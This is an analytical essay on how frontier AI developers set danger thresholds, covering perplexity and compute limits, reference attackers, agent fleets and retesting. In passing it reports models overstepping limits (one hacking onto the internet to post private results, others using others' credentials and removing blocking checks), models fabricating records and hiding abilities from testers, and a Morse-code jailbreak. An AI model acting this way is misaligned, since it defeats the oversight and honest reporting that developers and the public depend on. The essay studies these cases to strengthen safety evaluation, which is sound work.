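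| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Realistic attackers | Scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting; possible theft of weights | Yes, at a high level of research ability |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | From people with basic training to state-backed groups; Anthropic's staff for AI research | Money and skills for one weapons team; otherwise general | Yes, with its own threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Google's research teams for one AI research level | Scaffolding, with no stated budget | Yes, partly exploratory |
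| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.2 | Relevant misuse actors and the expected use context | Must match both; no figures | Yes, as loss of control |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | None for elicitation | None | Yes, as evasion of human control |
| NIST draft misuse guidance, January 2025 | Threat actors that the developer identifies | Left to the developer | No |

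## Thresholds that name no actor: training compute and perplexity

Most of these policies depend on tests that somebody has to run well. A developer could instead base its threshold on something it can measure without eliciting the model's abilities, such as training compute or perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text. A poor scaffold, a refusal or a small testing budget wouldn't change either measurement. European law already uses training compute in this way, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the industry set limits using perplexity.

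### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer then has extra duties, including evaluating the model, though it may argue that the model is an exception.

Anyone who knows the number of chips, their speed and the training time can estimate the total. Microsoft says it pretrained its MAI-2 Base model in 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, which is a plausible guess, the total would be

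16,000 × 38 × 86,400 × 10^15 ≈ 5 × 10^25

or about five times the EU's figure. (There are 86,400 seconds in a day.)

A compute threshold becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match a model trained at the EU's threshold two years later with about an eighth of the compute. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has reportedly told staff that MAI-2 outperforms the model behind GPT-5.6 with about a quarter of the training compute. Nobody has independently verified this, but if it is right, a compute threshold could cover the weaker model but not the stronger one.

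### How to calculate perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. To measure perplexity, a tester takes text that was not in the training data and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Researchers also call log-perplexity the cross-entropy loss.

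Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the log-perplexity is −ln(0.01)/4, or about 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2. This is about the same perplexity as if the model had given every token a probability of one in three. Better predictions lower both scores. If a better model gave the last token a probability of 0.4, its log-perplexity would be about 0.80 and its perplexity about 2.2.

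The tester reads these probabilities directly from the model, without building a scaffold or running repeated attempts. A developer can also take the measurement at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Measuring before anyone has turned the model into an agent is valuable when the danger comes from research inside the company.

### Pachocki's proposal

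Pachocki's essay of 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026), separates forming a model's abilities from eliciting them. Pretraining produces a base model with latent abilities, many of them hard to predict. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw those abilities out for particular uses. He concedes that new algorithms can blur the distinction between stages of training but thinks it still holds. If he is right, an evaluator, someone who steals the model and a deployed agent all start from the same latent abilities, and perplexity is a way to measure them.

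OpenAI published results for its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The perplexities below assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
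| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent model given open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The scores have recently improved much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published values. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to the range Pachocki expects next would take about five or six months at the faster pace and about three years at the slower one.

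Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. But he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models, and he expects it to contribute more. After OpenAI upgraded to the model at 0.76, solutions to open mathematical problems began arriving one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. AI would also help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to make the full acceleration safe. He is describing a usable band that might close quickly, because the same models would improve their successors faster than people could learn to monitor them.

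Pachocki therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as building a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. After the first limit, the industry would agree on further ones. He also wants developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses such models, on how to evaluate them and challenge the safety arguments for them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date.

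Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, endorsed the idea on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), they called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and said that, alongside other evaluations, it was the most promising basis for shared thresholds. They thought the conditions for passing the first threshold should concern monitorability, because more capable models had become harder to monitor. They also wanted limits on how far AI surpasses people, even if it is perfectly aligned. Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

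Support from outside OpenAI is more informative. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits in many possible schemes. Mowshowitz also quotes a METR staff member, speaking personally, who was unsure perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

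### Different tokenizers and different data

The first difficulty Pachocki himself lists is comparing companies. Perplexity is an average per token, and companies use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose another company's tokenizer cuts the four-token text above into only two tokens, and its model gives the whole text the same probability of 0.01. That model's log-perplexity is −ln(0.01)/2, or about 2.30. This is twice the first model's, although both models predicted the text equally well.

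A tester can fix this problem fairly easily by dividing by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. If the text is 16 bytes long, both models score about 0.42 bits per byte. Suleyman has suggested that future comparisons may need this unit. He could compare Microsoft's models with OpenAI's directly because they share a tokenizer. With OpenAI's permission, he reported a score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set, which he described as close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

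Agreeing on which text to use is harder. A model trained on a lot of code will predict code well, whatever its other abilities. Pachocki says code would be a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. He chose it for the newer models because it is the measure OpenAI relies on most today. A broader collection of text would help, but a single average over it can hide differences between subjects. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a benchmark that covers 546 domains of English text and code.

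The choice of text also gives developers a way to game the threshold. If the limit depends on predicting code, a developer near it could, without breaking any rule, train on less code and more mathematics to keep its score within the limit while the model improved elsewhere. Using perplexity prevents the developer from testing its model half-heartedly, but the developer still has a reason to want a reassuring result. A secret test set that covers many subjects would make gaming the threshold harder, provided that someone other than the developers kept it.

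Even OpenAI's series may not be fully consistent. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, accepts the reported values and uses them to support his view that pretraining continues to improve.

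### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

A more serious objection, which Pachocki also raises, is that reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also score similarly. He concludes that, apart from the larger size of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after the first stage.

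The tokenizer could explain a little of this. The newer one has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer, longer tokens that are harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for that, its later models predict text somewhat better than the graph shows. But reasoning training was clearly responsible for much of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's perplexity would have let through nearly three years of progress.

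Pachocki could reply that this fits his account, in which GPT-4 could already make productive use of step-by-step reasoning and OpenAI's later training elicited that ability. On this view, perplexity measured what GPT-4 could become, which the tests of 2023 missed because they measured only what people had managed to elicit by then.

The reply is plausible, but it makes the limit harder to set. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) recalls that OpenAI first became confident in mid-2023, after it had released GPT-4, that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. So when GPT-4 came out, even OpenAI did not know how much more it would get from a base model of that quality.

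### Setting a limit without knowing what lies beyond it

Pachocki accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. He doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70, and says current tests may not cover it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point more bluntly in response to the graph.

Some experimental evidence links perplexity to ability. Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and models that reached the same pretraining loss performed equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, they did no better than random guessing until the loss fell below a particular value, and then began to improve. But the models shared a data source, a tokenizer and an architecture, which competing companies' models generally don't. The sudden improvements are also a concern, because testing a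 model whose loss is just above such a value would not show what the next model could do.

No one knows the lowest possible score either. Some of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity can't reach zero. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.40, the same improvement would remove only 22%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to mean larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If he is right, limits set at equal intervals would allow a larger leap each time.

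A limit can still be useful to people who can't predict what lies beyond it. That uncertainty might lead them to set it slightly beyond the best existing model and use the pause to test and improve their monitoring. This makes sense for controlling the pace of the whole industry. It is less helpful to a developer deciding whether a particular model is safe to use for alignment research, because the developer still needs to know what that model can do.

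### Whether the choice of reference actor disappears

Turning perplexity into a danger threshold requires an estimate of what a base model with a given score could become, which depends on who is working with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at a log-perplexity of 0.70 when the developer's own evaluators work with it, and that every fall of 0.05 doubles its time horizon. Someone with an elicitation gap of four can get two more doublings out of the same model, so for that person a model becomes dangerous at 0.80. OpenAI's recent models are between those two values, so whether they were over the limit would depend on which actor was chosen.

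Measuring perplexity does not depend on anyone's skill at elicitation, which is an improvement. But whoever sets the limit still has to decide whose skill to allow for, and the evidence from GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggests allowing for that of the strongest developer several years later. They could at least make that decision openly and in advance, but they would have to revisit it, because elicitation methods improve while a base model's perplexity stays the same.

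A limit on perplexity alone might even encourage more elicitation. A company that had reached the limit could still spend freely on reasoning training, scaffolds and test-time compute. That could give it a better assistant for alignment research without a new base model, but it could also make the model more dangerous without changing its perplexity. Pachocki, Altman and Brockman all want other measurements alongside perplexity, and this risk is why those measurements are needed. But the results of any that test ability will again depend on who does the eliciting.

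Their condition for crossing the limit also favours one actor. Better monitoring does nothing about a stolen copy, so an industry that improved its monitoring and then moved to a lower perplexity could make its own use of AI safer while increasing the danger from theft. To cover thieves as well, the condition would have to include security for the weights.

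## Choosing one actor or a rule that covers several

A developer still has to choose a reference actor if it uses training compute or perplexity, so it needs a rule for choosing. It could add a safety margin to its own evaluators' result, or estimate what realistic attackers would get from the model. It could use the strongest actor able to reach the model under the model's actual security and permissions. Or it could set separate thresholds for misuse, theft and a misaligned agent.

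### The developer's result plus a margin

Under the margin rule, the developer tests the model as well as it can and acts when the result reaches the danger level divided by a fixed number. With a danger level of 160 hours and a margin of two, it acts at 80 hours. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) suggests conservative thresholds to address two problems that evaluators can't fix by working harder: some people keep their best elicitation methods secret, and a state may own better training data, such as a private collection of software vulnerabilities.

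The right margin is hard to choose. Measured gaps run from about 1 to about 7, so a margin of two could be needlessly large or far too small. UK AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a margin that suits one model may not suit the next. Goemans and colleagues want independent reviewers to read the elicitation record and the transcripts of individual runs. That would expose careless testing, but outsiders still couldn't check the margin, because the records can't show what somebody else would have achieved.

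A developer can also apply a margin without setting a number, by acting as soon as it can't rule the danger out. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for cyberattacks and paused any work on the model that didn't meet new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company reached that view on 7 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, so the precautions began 25 days before the confirmation. With weaker elicitation, though, Astra's scores might have been too low to raise concern.

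### Realistic attackers

Testing for realistic attackers can take less effort. Goemans and colleagues point out that limited elicitation may be enough when the attacker is unsophisticated, while a state calls for the best methods available. But the developer must first describe the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares how twelve AI developers' policies do this for weapons and cyberattacks. Magic describes a talented computer-science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of compute. Others write "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker.

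Zhang argues that realism is "an actor-relative property", so a developer that doesn't specify the attacker has made a promise nobody can check. One of his examples is whether a test should allow five attempts or 100. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 23% with five attempts and 99% with 100. The same model could therefore pass or fail the test depending on how patient and well-funded the evaluators assume the attacker is.

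He proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Evaluators would write the description before the test, as medical researchers publish their analysis plans before a trial. This would make it harder for a developer to choose a weaker attacker after seeing the score. Outside graders could then compare the test with the description, though at present they often lack the figures to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft's policy 75% for justifying that its elicitation matches what attackers could do, but noted that the policy doesn't specify the attackers' assumed resources.

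Even a precise description of an attacker leaves out an AI agent that acts for itself. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, assumes a person with general scientific literacy, no special expertise, no laboratory and ordinary access to a commercial model. It excludes agents that work alone for long periods. That limit is sensible for a test of misuse, but a good result would be almost no evidence that a company can safely let the model do research.

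### The strongest actor able to reach the model

The strongest actor should mean the one with the lowest danger threshold, D / g, which isn't always the one with the largest elicitation gap. A thief with a gap of four and few chips may be less dangerous than a customer with a gap of two and as many chips as they can rent.

To apply this rule, the developer lists everyone who can reach the model. The developer's security determines which thieves belong on the list, and its permissions determine what its staff and agents can do. The list has to reflect what they are able to do, even if the rules forbid it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to keep its benchmark results private. It hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly, so a list based on its intended permissions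 would have been wrong.

The rule also needs a cut-off for how likely an actor must be to get the model before it counts. A determined state has at least a small chance of stealing almost any model, so without a cut-off the developer would have to count such a state in nearly every case. But a small change in the cut-off may add or remove the actor that sets the threshold.

Security specialists can check whether the controls work. Estimating a state's skill is harder, and governments probably know the most about it. Goemans and colleagues recommend working with national cybersecurity authorities because some attack methods are secret. OpenAI similarly said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber abilities before deployment.

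### A threshold for each threat

Separate thresholds let the developer match its response to the threat, whereas a single threshold would show only that something has to change. The developer improves security if the model crosses the threshold for theft, and cuts the agents' compute and permissions if it crosses the one for a misaligned agent.

Companies already set several thresholds, but mostly sort them by ability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracked biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It treated long-range autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research topics that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. These abilities matter most for a misaligned agent, so a developer that wanted a threshold for each threat would have had the least to build on for misalignment.

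The main weakness is that acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one, as Goemans and colleagues note. If misuse, theft and a misaligned agent each carry an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the total is about 3%. To keep the total at 1%, the developer can allow only about a third of a per cent for each, which lowers all three danger levels.

The threats can also combine. Transformer raises the possibility that a malicious insider could get a well-behaved AI to hand its own weights to a foreign government. That would be both misuse and theft, carried out by an agent, and three separate teams might each assume another team was responsible. Specialists can check each threshold more easily than one combined number, but somebody also has to check the total risk. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to rely on third parties for this, including government bodies.

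### One model in three settings

Suppose a model has a time horizon of 60 hours on its developer's tests, and models become useful for alignment research at 20 hours. The developer is considering three ways to use it. It could lock the weights on an isolated network and let a small group of researchers run a few closely watched agents. It could sell a public fine-tuning service. Or it could run tens of thousands of research agents inside the company. In all three cases, the most capable states still have a realistic chance of stealing the weights.

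The table shows the threshold for each actor, with invented danger levels and gaps.

| Setting | Customers | State thief | The developer's agents | Who governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked weights, research only | No access | 320 / 4 = 80 hours | 240 / 1.5 = 160 hours | The thief, at 80 |
| Public fine-tuning service | 100 / 2 = 50 hours | 320 / 4 = 80 hours | 240 / 1.5 = 160 hours | The customers, at 50 |
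| Large internal fleet | No access | 320 / 4 = 80 hours | 200 / 5 = 40 hours | The agents, at 40 |

The danger level for customers is low because there are many of them and a dangerous research request can look harmless. Agents in a fleet have a larger gap because they can build tools and pool their compute. Their danger level is also lower because people can't watch so many agents as closely.

The four rules then give these thresholds, using a danger level of 160 hours and a margin of two for the margin rule:

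| Setting | Developer's result plus margin | Realistic attackers | Strongest actor | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked weights, research only | 80 | 80 | 80 | Theft 80, agents 160 |
| Public fine-tuning service | 80 | 50 | 50 | Misuse 50, theft 80, agents 160 |
| Large internal fleet | 80 | 80 | 40 | Theft 80, agents 40 |

At 60 hours, the model passes in the locked setting under every rule. The margin rule also allows the fine-tuning service and the fleet, because it doesn't depend on how the developer uses the model. Testing for realistic attackers blocks the fine-tuning service but allows the fleet, because its agents aren't attackers. Only the strongest-actor rule and the separate thresholds block both.

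Now suppose the developer improves its security enough to stop even the most capable states. In the locked setting, the thief comes off the list and the threshold doubles to 160 hours. If horizons double every four months, the usable band grows from eight months to twelve. In the fleet, the threshold stays at 40 hours and the band at four months. The agents need access to the model and the company's systems to do their work, so no defence against outsiders can take them off the list.

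The developer can still weaken the agents' position. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI built a control system that can stop research workloads from producing further output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Such a system raises the level of capability at which agents become dangerous. The article also explains that internal use is riskier than training in isolation because OpenAI's staff can give models access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure.

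The example supports using the strongest-actor rule to decide which actors belong on the list, then setting a threshold for each. The lowest threshold applies, and the others show how much the developer would gain by addressing the danger from the actor with the lowest. In the fleet, removing the danger from agents would raise the threshold only to 80 hours, which is the thief's threshold.

### Testing again as methods improve

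All these thresholds go out of date as elicitation improves. Clymer doubts that any test team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, whose future methods the developer would need to know.

Clymer's answer is to divide a changing deployment into periods in which conditions stay roughly the same, and to test for each period in turn. The developer then needs a margin only for the improvements that arrive before the next test. If the gap between its last test and current methods doubles every d months, and it tests every t months, the margin has to be

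2^(t / d)

With an invented doubling time of eight months, testing every four months requires a margin of about 1.4, and testing once a year requires about 2.8.

Some discoveries come suddenly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. A developer should therefore also retest when something important changes, such as a new scaffold or a larger compute budget. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives another reason. If a model keeps learning while it works, its weights change, and it may lose some of its safety training. A fixed schedule alone is a poor guide to when such a model needs retesting.

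Testing after deployment is already common in company policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It protects people because a developer that holds the weights can act on a bad result by adding a filter, reducing access or shutting the model down.

Once the weights are out, the developer can still run the test but can do little about the result, so t effectively has no end. With the same doubling time, a copy that has been out for two years needs a margin of eight, and that margin keeps growing. Goemans and colleagues conclude that the safety argument for an open model may need more foresight. Yet Zhang finds that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not said publicly whom they are guarding against.

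### Making the agent the tester

If people can't anticipate everything an agent would try, a developer can assign the testing to agents. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that learned to attack other models over many rounds while they learned to defend themselves. Most of its attacks hide instructions in text that the target will read. One of its creators called it "extremely persistent", and OpenAI says it found a type of attack its researchers had not seen before, which inserts a false entry into another model's written reasoning.

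By November, OpenAI was using teams of its strongest models to test whether its containment held. In December, it described "auditor agents" that use considerable compute to search for misalignment. An auditor changes the task or its surroundings, watches how the model responds, and adapts its next attempt. The auditors found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns these findings into fixed tests and plans to make the auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

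One clear advantage of agents over a human team as testers is that their skill rises with each new model, so they may keep pace with the deployed agents they stand in for. To measure an elicitation gap, though, a developer would have to give them a different job, raising the model's score on the danger tests by any means a deployed agent could use. The experiments with self-improving scaffolds have done much the same on ordinary benchmarks.

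The approach fails if the model holds back. A model that underperforms when evaluators test it might also put little effort into the search when it is the tester. Suppose each auditor misses one hidden ability in five. Two auditors that fail independently would both miss only one in 25, but copies of the same model, with the same reason to hide abilities, might all miss the same one in five, however many were used.

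A developer could use an older model or another company's as the auditor, but it might be less able to draw out what the newest model can do. The developer could also check the auditor by hiding a known ability in a test model, as in experiments with password-locked models, and seeing whether the auditor recovers it. This would catch an incompetent auditor but might miss one that recognises the exercise and reports the planted ability without revealing its own.

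OpenAI's own results suggest that recognising a test can distort a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Models that often reasoned about how evaluators would judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. If an agent draws out an ability, that is therefore good evidence that the ability exists, but failing to draw it out is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger making the same point about existing tests in general, which he says "cannot show that it is safe."

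### Strict thresholds and lost safety research

A developer that allows for the most capable thief, the largest fleet and years of improvement in elicitation methods may find that no model is both useful and below the threshold. It would then give up the alignment research it wanted to use AI for, perhaps while less careful companies carried on.

A strict rule can slow research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new security requirements took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to its research. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, as saying that people are "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs meet the requirements. OpenAI later stopped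 training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days, nearly a tenth of a four-month band.

The reply is that a wide band based on weak elicitation is a measurement error. In the fleet example, a developer that assumed a twofold gap instead of a fivefold one would set its threshold at 100 hours when it should be 40. It would appear to gain more than five months, but its agents would already be past the danger level during that time, so correcting the error would not reduce the time available for safe research.

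This reply is convincing where someone has measured the gap. It is weaker where the gap is a guess, as it is for AI research, because overestimating the gap is also a measurement error. Small safety margins can also compound unnoticed. Suppose the best estimates are a danger level of 160 hours and a twofold gap, which give a threshold of 80 hours. If one team halves the danger level to be safe, another doubles the gap and a manager adds a twofold margin, the threshold falls to 10 hours. That is below the lower edge of 20 hours, so the band disappears. A developer can avoid this by using its best estimates throughout and adding one explicit margin at the end.

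A strict threshold also doesn't have to end the research. The 60-hour model is too dangerous for the large fleet but acceptable in the locked setting, where alignment researchers could still use it. OpenAI made a similar choice when it gave priority to moving safety and alignment work into its secured environments. The developer loses scale, and how much that matters depends on Carlsmith's case for AI labour. Strictness does little harm if a few closely watched agents can do the most important alignment work, but the objection keeps much of its force if safety research needs tens of thousands of agents to keep up with capabilities research.

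### Who gains from a lenient threshold

The developer usually makes these judgements itself, and a lenient result lets it keep using and selling the model. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model performs poorly on, and that developers have strong incentives against shutting a model down. Under each of the four rules, a developer can reach a lenient result, even in good faith, by picking a small margin, imagining a weak attacker, overrating its own security or leaving a threat off the list.

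OpenAI's 2025 framework gives the people who assess the danger some distance from those who run the business, but the people who run the business still decide. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI itself says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that outside assessors add protection against "self-confirmation".

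Developers sometimes have their own reasons to be strict. A theft or an escaped agent would harm the company, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company, so the developer has less reason to be strict than they do.

Writing down the margin, the attackers and the list of actors before testing would help, because any later change would be visible. It would also help to give somebody a reason to find a high score. AI companies already pay outsiders who discover weaknesses in their products, and they could likewise pay an independent team for each danger test on which it gets a higher score from the model than the developer's own evaluators did.
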